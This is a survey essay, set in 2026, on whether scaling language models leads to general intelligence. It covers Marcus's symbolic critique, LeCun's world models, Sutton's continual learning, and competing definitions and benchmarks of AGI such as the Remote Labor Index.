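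A newer approach lets a language model propose hypotheses, in English or in code, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh them. Researchers then don't have to list the hypotheses in advance, and the search starts with sensible candidates. This approach works on the number game, where researchers have estimated the prior from people's own judgements. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses program synthesis on a much larger scale, though Bayesian weighing is not its main focus. It looks for programs that reproduce the mistakes people and machines make on puzzles with coloured grids. For example, a program might use a fixed number that happens to fit some of the examples instead of calculating a shape's height. One procedure produced 16,661,032 candidate programs. Bowers and Davis's worry applies here too, because with so many programs, some will match a person's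 mistake by luck.

Such hybrids get their breadth from the language model, so they are weak evidence that probabilistic models could have become general without one. They are somewhat better evidence that a neural network benefits from working with explicit programs.

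## The case that neural networks need added components

Several prominent researchers would keep neural networks but doubt that making language models bigger and training them further will be enough for general intelligence. They disagree about what is missing. Gary Marcus, for example, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols.

| Researcher | Missing part | Reason given | Proposed mechanism |
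|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Rules that apply to any value | Networks generalise badly outside their training data | Join networks with logic, programs and databases |
| Yann LeCun | A model of how the physical world behaves | Acting well requires predicting consequences | Learn from video by predicting abstract representations |
| Rich Sutton | Learning throughout life | Language models imitate people and stop learning on release | Agents that keep learning from the results of their actions |
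| Demis Hassabis | Learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, better planning | People have these abilities and current systems lack them | One or two further breakthroughs |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalisation as reliable as a person's | Models do well on tests and then fail at simple work | New research, which he has not described |

### Copying a number

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output whatever number he put in. The numbers were in binary, so 12 was 1100 and 15 was 1111. He trained the networks only on even numbers, which end in 0. They copied most even numbers correctly, including some they had never seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a typical network answered 14. Adding units or layers made no difference.

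Backpropagation explains the failure. It changes each weight in proportion to the input passing through it. The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output learned to give 0 every time, because 0 was always right. Each output had its own weights, so nothing the network learned about copying the other digits carried over to the last one.

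A person who sees a few of these examples concludes that the answer is always the same as the question. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, explains this ability in terms of variables. In algebra, x can stand for any number. Binding x to 15 means temporarily giving it that value, and an instruction such as "output x" then works whether or not anyone has tried it on 15. Marcus calls this machinery symbol manipulation, and all ordinary software depends on it. He thinks people have something like it from infancy. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds about two minutes of invented syllables in patterns such as "la ta ta", and the infants could then recognise the same pattern in new syllables.

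The 1997 result is solid, but it concerns one network design. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have learned to copy the last digit along with the rest. Convolutional networks share weights across an image, and language models apply the same weights to every token. Marcus agrees that convolution solves the problem for objects that move around in a picture, but argues that it solves little else. He is right that people had to think of weight sharing and build it in, but it is a much smaller addition than a system of logic.

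### The ten concerns of 2018

*Deep Learning* lists ten concerns about deep learning. It needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to represent the nested structure of a sentence, and struggles with inferences that go beyond the text. It is opaque, hard to combine with existing knowledge, unable to tell causes from correlations, and dependent on a stable world. Its answers can't be fully trusted, and engineers find it hard to build on.

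Several of these claims now look wrong. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from a verbal definition, and gave the example of a "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21. A user can now define such a word for a chatbot in one sentence and use it in the next. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried applying deep learning to questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Two years later he gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Today's models easily answer both the salad and the frog questions.

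The concern about trust has held up better. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks on answering questions about passages of text. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passages cut the networks' average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Marcus calls a system "pointillistic" if it succeeds on one case and fails unpredictably on another that looks almost the same. He would expect such failures to shift to other cases as models improve, rather than disappear.

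Marcus's favourite recent example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he recalls a 2025 finding by Apple researchers that language models could solve the puzzle with a few disks but failed completely with more. The solution for n disks follows a simple rule: the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. A few lines of code implementing this rule can solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

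The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would finish the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time, so it could know the rule and still fail. But a conventional program makes no mistakes, which is the property Marcus wants. A language model can achieve this by writing and running such a program. It is then debatable whether the model has solved the puzzle itself or needed an added component.

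Marcus also cites business results. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote in November that generative AI systems were still poor at following instructions, and he took companies' disappointing returns on AI as a sign that the technology was unreliable. Returns depend on prices, management and much else, so they are weak evidence about whether networks need symbols.

### Joining networks with symbols

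A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs or other symbols. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes a "broad church" of such designs.

In the simplest systems, the neural network translates and another program calculates. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT how far Chicago is from Tokyo, the model can turn the question into a query for the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, which looks up the answer. Other systems turn a puzzle written in English into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, whose steps are correct by construction, although the translation can still be wrong.

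Another design puts the rules into training. Suppose a network like CheXNet has one output for "pneumonia" and another for "no finding". An X-ray can't be both, but nothing in the ordinary loss says so. If the outputs are p and q, and we treat them as independent, the probability of breaking the rule is pq. Training can then add a penalty:

L(rule) = −log(1 − pq)

A network that outputs 0.8 and 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.82, and one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.09. The penalty discourages contradictions, but Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may still break such a rule after training.

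AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry problems, alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests something to add, such as a new point, and the engine tries again. The engine makes all the deductions, which guarantees that the proof is logically valid.

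All these designs need knowledge in symbolic form, and writing it by hand has a bad record. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began CYC, a project to write down common sense in logic. It has taken thousands of person-years, and Marcus concedes that most people who know of it think it failed. He therefore expects a robust system to learn most of its knowledge, including abstract and causal knowledge, and says that symbol manipulation alone does not satisfactorily explain learning.

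Some supporters would use symbols to avoid scaling. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reason deeply only in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where people had already worked out rigorous abstractions. They propose building similar abstractions for other subjects, such as a graph of medical facts and how they relate, and using them to generate training problems for small specialist models. Another model would split each question and send the parts to the right specialists. Breadth would then come from a large collection of narrow systems, which is close to saying that applied AI leads to AGI after all. The proposal is still mainly a research plan, and it would have difficulty with questions that no existing specialist covers.

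A small experiment by Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, gives the hybrid idea some direct support. Their system searches for short programs that explain coloured-grid puzzles, using no neural network and taking about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it solved 31.53% of the puzzles in a public contest, and Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either system alone. The contest limits how much computing an entry can use, so the result shows that symbolic methods can save computing, but not that a larger network would need them.

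Sutton and LeCun reject the proposal. Sutton told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American republished, that the bitter lesson still holds and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The article also reports LeCun's view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Marcus replies that successful hybrids already exist, including the Go program AlphaGo, but Sutton credits the victory at Go to general methods. Both readings are fair and differ mostly in how they classify the program, because its tree of possible moves is a symbolic structure but contains very little human knowledge about Go.

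### LeCun's world models

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, however large they get. At Davos in January 2026, he said they had succeeded because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Language models can pass the bar exam, but nobody has a domestic robot. He thinks a system cannot plan without a world model that predicts what an action would lead to, and that language models lack one.

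An obvious way to learn such a model is to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, but much of a video is unpredictable. Suppose a leaf in the wind is equally likely to make a certain pixel black (0) or white (1). A network that minimises squared error will predict 0.5, because this gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting either 0 or 1 would give 0.5. The predicted pixel is therefore grey, which is never right, and the network uses much of its capacity on leaves when it should be learning about an approaching car.

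LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he set out in 2022. It works like this:

1. An encoder network turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, s(x), called a representation.
2. A second encoder does the same for a hidden or later part, y, to give s(y).
3. A predictor network takes s(x), together with information such as an action a, and guesses the second representation.
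4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and s(y):

L = ‖ predictor(s(x), a) − s(y) ‖

Because the network never has to draw the leaf, its encoders can leave out unpredictable details to lower the loss and still keep the car's position and speed.

The network could easily reach zero loss without learning anything if both encoders gave the same numbers for every video. Designers have to prevent this collapse, often by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, so that the two cannot quickly converge on the same constant output.

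Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the commands the arm had received. Researchers gave the model a photograph of the result they wanted. It used its predictor to estimate the results of many sequences of commands, chose the sequence whose predicted result had the representation closest to the photograph's, carried out the first step and planned again. Meta reported that the arm succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in unfamiliar places. That is impressive for so little robot data, though a person would almost never fail at the same task.

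LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which aims to learn world models of this kind from video.

His argument about pixels is good, but it applies much less to text. When two words are equally likely, a language model can give each a 50% probability without blending them. The claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions also looks too strong for software, where agents routinely change code, anticipate the effect and check it. He may well be right about homes and roads. Even there, better robots built on JEPA would show that his method works, but only a lasting failure of the alternatives would show that it was necessary.

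### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton does not consider language models a good example of the lesson in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, though the essay is a favourite of people who believe in scaling. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen. During a conversation, the model gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and its weights don't change if the user responds unexpectedly. He also said that predicting the next token isn't a goal in any serious sense, because it doesn't involve trying to change the world.

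He would build an agent that acts, observes the result and keeps learning for as long as it runs. It would have a policy for choosing actions, a way of keeping track of its situation, a model of what its actions lead to, and a value function, which estimates how well things are going. Rewards may come very late, so the agent has to learn from its own changing estimates. Sutton developed a method for this in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. In a simple form,

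V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the situation that follows, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 80%. With α at 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 53% before the game is over.

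Part of Sutton's criticism applies mainly to pretraining, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting things right. His remaining criticism is that learning normally stops when the developer releases the model. The harness can partly make up for this by storing notes, which work well for facts and plans but less well for skills. For example, a chess player who can see at a glance that a position looks dangerous can't write notes that would let another player do the same just by reading them.

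Continuing to train a network is also difficult, because learning something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989. A system that learned throughout its life would need some protection against it, and Sutton's proposal has not yet been demonstrated at the scale of today's models.

### Hassabis, Sutskever and the 2025 survey

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, takes a milder view. In January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, Kahn reports, but gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. He sets a high standard for AGI, which must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. It would therefore have to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them.

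The mathematics of autumn 2026 meets only half of that standard, because people had posed the problems. No one yet knows whether a model can ask a question as good as Riemann's, and finding out would take years, because the worth of a conjecture depends on what others later do with it.

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, that the years of scaling were giving way to a new period of research. He finds it strange that models do so well on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that, bring back the first. He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a better career from a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that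 something important would still be missing. He has kept his ideas about what is missing private, so outsiders cannot assess them.

Both men know the technology extremely well. Like LeCun, they also lead organisations whose value depends on research breakthroughs, so they have reasons to believe that breakthroughs are needed. The heads of companies that have spent heavily on data centres likewise have reasons to believe in scaling.

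In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds worked at universities and about a fifth in corporate research. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

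The survey's wording matters as much as its sample, because someone who expected reinforcement learning to lead to AGI could have answered "unlikely" on the grounds that it was a new approach, not a larger version of an old one. The survey is good evidence that only a minority of researchers were confident in pure scaling in early 2025. But it came a year and a half before the systems and results of autumn 2026, so it is poor evidence of what researchers would say now.

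### Components that a network learns for itself

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on a set of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it turned each game into a compact symbolic model in its own shorthand. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He said the key unknown was how robust the ability is, expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and regretted that OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works.

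Astra fits one of Gary Marcus's claims but may count against another. In 2020 he bet that any robust system would turn out to have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them, and Astra's notes fit that prediction well. In 2018, however, he wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. If Astra learned to write its shorthand through ordinary training, nobody had to supply the symbols, which counts against the claim that engineers must add them. That would also support Sutton's view that systems should discover structure for themselves. OpenAI could partly settle the question by disclosing what it built into Astra.

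Networks can also learn something like variable binding internally. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", small circuits that form in language models during training without anyone designing them. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit finds the token that followed the first A and predicts B. This works even on random sequences of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases. B behaves much like a variable that can take any value.

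Marcus foresaw this kind of case. He wrote in 2020 that if a successful network's parts turned out to correspond to symbol manipulation, both sides would win, and if none of them did, symbol manipulation would have lost. This test is fair in principle but hard to fail, because a system that gives the right answer for every x must treat x consistently somewhere, and a determined analyst can usually describe that part as an operation on a variable. The claim about engineering is easier to test and matters more for deciding what to build.

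Even that claim needs a clear definition of an addition. Belle and Marcus mention but do not resolve a debate over whether a Python interpreter makes a model neurosymbolic in the same way a logic solver does. They do count AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, since a language model proposes steps and Lean checks them. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also neurosymbolic, because Claude helped find the argument and Lean made it possible to trust it. If every model with access to software counts, the neurosymbolic camp has already won the debate, but only because its position then includes much of what its opponents were going to do anyway.

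Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, drew a different lesson from that proof. He called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that a real AGI would not have needed Alpöge's guidance. He also called the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later said was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the true length is about 60,000 pages. Marcus's point about guidance is a fair objection to the claim that the proof shows AGI has arrived. But it doesn't establish what is missing, because Alpöge may have supplied judgement that more training would provide, or something that no amount of training would.

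Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making a Nobel-calibre discovery and turning ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no system had succeeded at any of the ten. If he loses, he will have underestimated the technology, but he could still say that the winning system used symbols.

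A sharper test would give long tasks with unfamiliar rules to a network that has no interpreter, solver or hand-built rules and was trained only to predict data and then to earn rewards. If the network was as reliable on slight variations of those tasks as on the originals, the engineering claim would be wrong. LeCun's position would fail if a robot controlled by a model trained mainly on text could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. It would count against Sutton's position if a model with fixed weights, keeping good notes, improved as much in its first year at a new job as a person would.

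## How the answer depends on the definition of general intelligence

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The second event should follow fairly soon after the first, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites both dates and argues that people defend opposite claims about AGI from much the same evidence because they mean different things by the term.

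### What a definition has to specify

According to Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies four things: which tasks count, how much each one counts, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. In simplified notation, the generality of a system A is

G(A) = Σ w(τ) × S(τ, A, B)

Here τ is a task, w(τ) is its share of the total weight, and S is the system's score on the task within a budget B of computation, time, data and tools.

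Suppose a system scores 90% on office tasks and 20% on household tasks. If office tasks carry 80% of the weight, its overall score is 76%. If the two kinds of task count equally, the same system scores 55%.

Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as generally intelligent. This matters most for systems near the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a system that passes 95% of tasks would still qualify if 1% of the weight moved to tasks it fails.

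Majumdar thinks "human-level" doesn't settle which tasks count or how to weight them, because people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of human tasks. People also fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as long arithmetic. This shows that the phrase is vague, but vague terms can still have clear cases. CheXNet isn't general on any sensible choice of tasks and weights. The choice matters for today's language models, which are much closer to the boundary of general intelligence.

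### Legg and Hutter's formal measure

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wanted one that didn't refer to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

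The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- μ is one environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

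There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

A narrow system scores very low on this measure. If an environment takes 10 bits to describe, a perfect result there adds about 0.001 to the score. If chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add about 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until it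 was reprogrammed.

The same arithmetic is the main weakness of the measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those below. A task as complex as running a hospital would therefore add practically nothing to the score. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the game would carry a lot of weight and Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant, but even a 20-bit change in K would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

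Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) developed a practical version that uses randomly sampled programs as environments, and tested it on simple learning agents. This version is not a standard test for language models. The measure also has no threshold for AGI, so even an exact score wouldn't establish whether a system had reached it. The measure is most useful for explaining how a system can be superb at one task and still have almost no general intelligence.

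### Most cognitive tasks

Google describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects this definition and those of other companies. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the idea more exact with a grid that includes a "Competent" level, set at the median skilled adult. Aguilera Briones thinks this level fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

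To update the 2023 ratings, which put ChatGPT at "Emerging", researchers would need a list of tasks and skilled people's scores on each. The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues proposed in 2026 are a step towards such a list, but Fletcher and Khan note that the grid itself does not specify which tasks count or how to sample them.

The standard is higher than it sounds because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge its English writing against adults who are fluent in English. A typical adult would do badly on a long list of skills judged this way, because few people can translate Japanese, read an X-ray and debug a database as well as the median person who does each of those things. If the list includes many specialist skills, no human being is a "Competent" general intelligence.

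The word "most", however, makes the level easier to reach, because a system could fail at nearly half the tasks, including some that every child can do. The system also doesn't need to be able to cook or climb stairs, because the grid focuses on cognitive tasks.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, tried to avoid the problem of specialist skills by testing for what a single well-educated adult can usually do. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

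| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | updating a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
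| Long-term memory storage | remembering a story or a correction later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas fluently, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

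Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as judging whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but scored zero for storing new memories, because it could not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next as a person does.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not appear to have scored a later model. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores from the same table. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so its score of 57 is a poor guide to how current models would score. Raising that number by guesswork would be wrong, though, since more skill at mathematics can't add any points.

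A new score would also depend on how graders treated the harness. An agent that writes notes and reads them a week later has a kind of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard workarounds such as very long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another, but Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system with its tools. The same agent could get zero for long-term storage under the first approach and a respectable score under the second.

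Giving every ability equal weight also causes problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, and its inability to remember anything new lowers the total by only ten. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the whole profile of scores.

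*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with a measure that reflects how balanced the abilities are. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, shows how much balance can matter. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its storage score is zero. If that score rose to 1 out of 10, the geometric mean would jump to about 49%, while the simple average would rise only from 57% to 58%. The ten separate scores are more informative than either mean, because the simple average barely reflects the lack of memory storage, while a tiny improvement in storage raises the geometric mean by about half the scale.

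The list leaves out physical skill and the senses of touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure a mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. Others disagree. The generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, because cognitive science treats the body as central to human thought:

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

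A system with perfect reasoning and no sensory or motor ability would score 0.5. Under this weighting, a language model is at most halfway to general intelligence, however well it reasons.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage that it concerns something people already measure, but using money as a measure of ability has odd consequences. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* points out that an iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. A general intelligence could also lose money if it was expensive to run.

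Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a better proposal. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

The Remote Labor Index tests something close to this. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 freelance projects, most of them past work bought from professionals on the platform Upwork. They include animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. Half of them had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The test works like this:

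1. The AI agent receives the client's written brief and files, such as a voice recording for an advertisement.
2. It produces the finished work, without help from a person.
3. Human judges open the files and compare them with what the professional delivered.
4. The project counts as automated if the judges think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

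In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50. The improvement is still large, since Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in the same round.

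Human judges are essential because the Center's automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%. Asked to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model. A judge could discover that the picture misrepresented the model only by opening the model in the right program, and AI judges also lack the skill to operate such programs.

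The agents didn't do worse on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine, at least across such varied work.

The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and a freelance project is much more self-contained than most jobs. A nurse or an office manager deals with interruptions, colleagues and responsibilities that last for months. The automation rate also counts every project equally, so 41.3% of the projects may not account for 41.3% of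 the money.

By this evidence, Fable 5.2 does not yet meet OpenAI's definition even for remote work. It falls short of "most", and the index counts work that only equals the professional's, while the charter requires a system to outperform people. But anyone who dismissed the possibility a year earlier because of the 2.5% figure would have been badly misled.

### An artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argued in 2025 that intelligence is the ability to adapt with limited resources, and that AGI should mean an artificial scientist. Such a system would decide what to investigate, form hypotheses, plan experiments and revise its views based on the results. The definition includes efficiency because a scientist has to learn from a few costly experiments. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, similarly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires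 new skills.

Nobody has turned Bennett's idea into a single test. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 cover only part of it, because people chose the problems and proofs need no experiments. Anthropic reports that its November model also solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices are closer to Bennett's idea, because a circuit can fail for reasons its designer didn't foresee.

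OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finished, without help, tasks that the company's researchers gave them in their ordinary work. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but the rate varied widely by type of task. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day.

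These figures come from real work, which makes them more relevant than most benchmarks, but OpenAI did not choose a fixed set of tasks in advance. Researchers may give agents only tasks they expect them to complete, which would make the success rate look too high. They may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make the rise from 23% in March understate the progress. The measure leaves out the choice of research question, and two to four hours is short compared with the months a research project can take. An agent with a perfect score would be an excellent research assistant, but it might still need someone else to decide what was worth investigating.

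### The announcement of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left others to decide for themselves. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* notes that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Gizmodo quotes his prediction that people will look back in a couple of years and say AGI was created "about this time".

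OpenAI's definition had become looser by then. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is much harder to test than the charter's wording about work. Astra would probably have failed the charter's test, since it completed only about 21% of the Remote Labor Index projects in the table that OpenAI's rival Anthropic published two months later.

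OpenAI's leaders have not been consistent about the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly questioned whether the term was useful, as Aguilera Briones observed in June 2026, while the company continued raising money to build AGI.

Researchers disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes three of them in *Scientific American*:

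- Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, had been using Astra. He said it did nothing that he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.
- Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thought a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.
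- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who had declared AGI already here in 2023, said it arrived with language. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of others.

Goertzel's first complaint is weak as an objection to *human-level* intelligence, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would be very general. His point about creativity is more serious, but it needs a test that separates a creative spark from the new mathematics that models already produce. Bach's standard excludes humans as well as today's models, because he wants a system that learns better than we do from less. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, and Bach's description seems to be an example.

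In people, language is separate from reasoning, and some patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such division. He may be right, but his argument still has a gap, because it explains how a model could be general without showing how well it does the many things a user might ask for.

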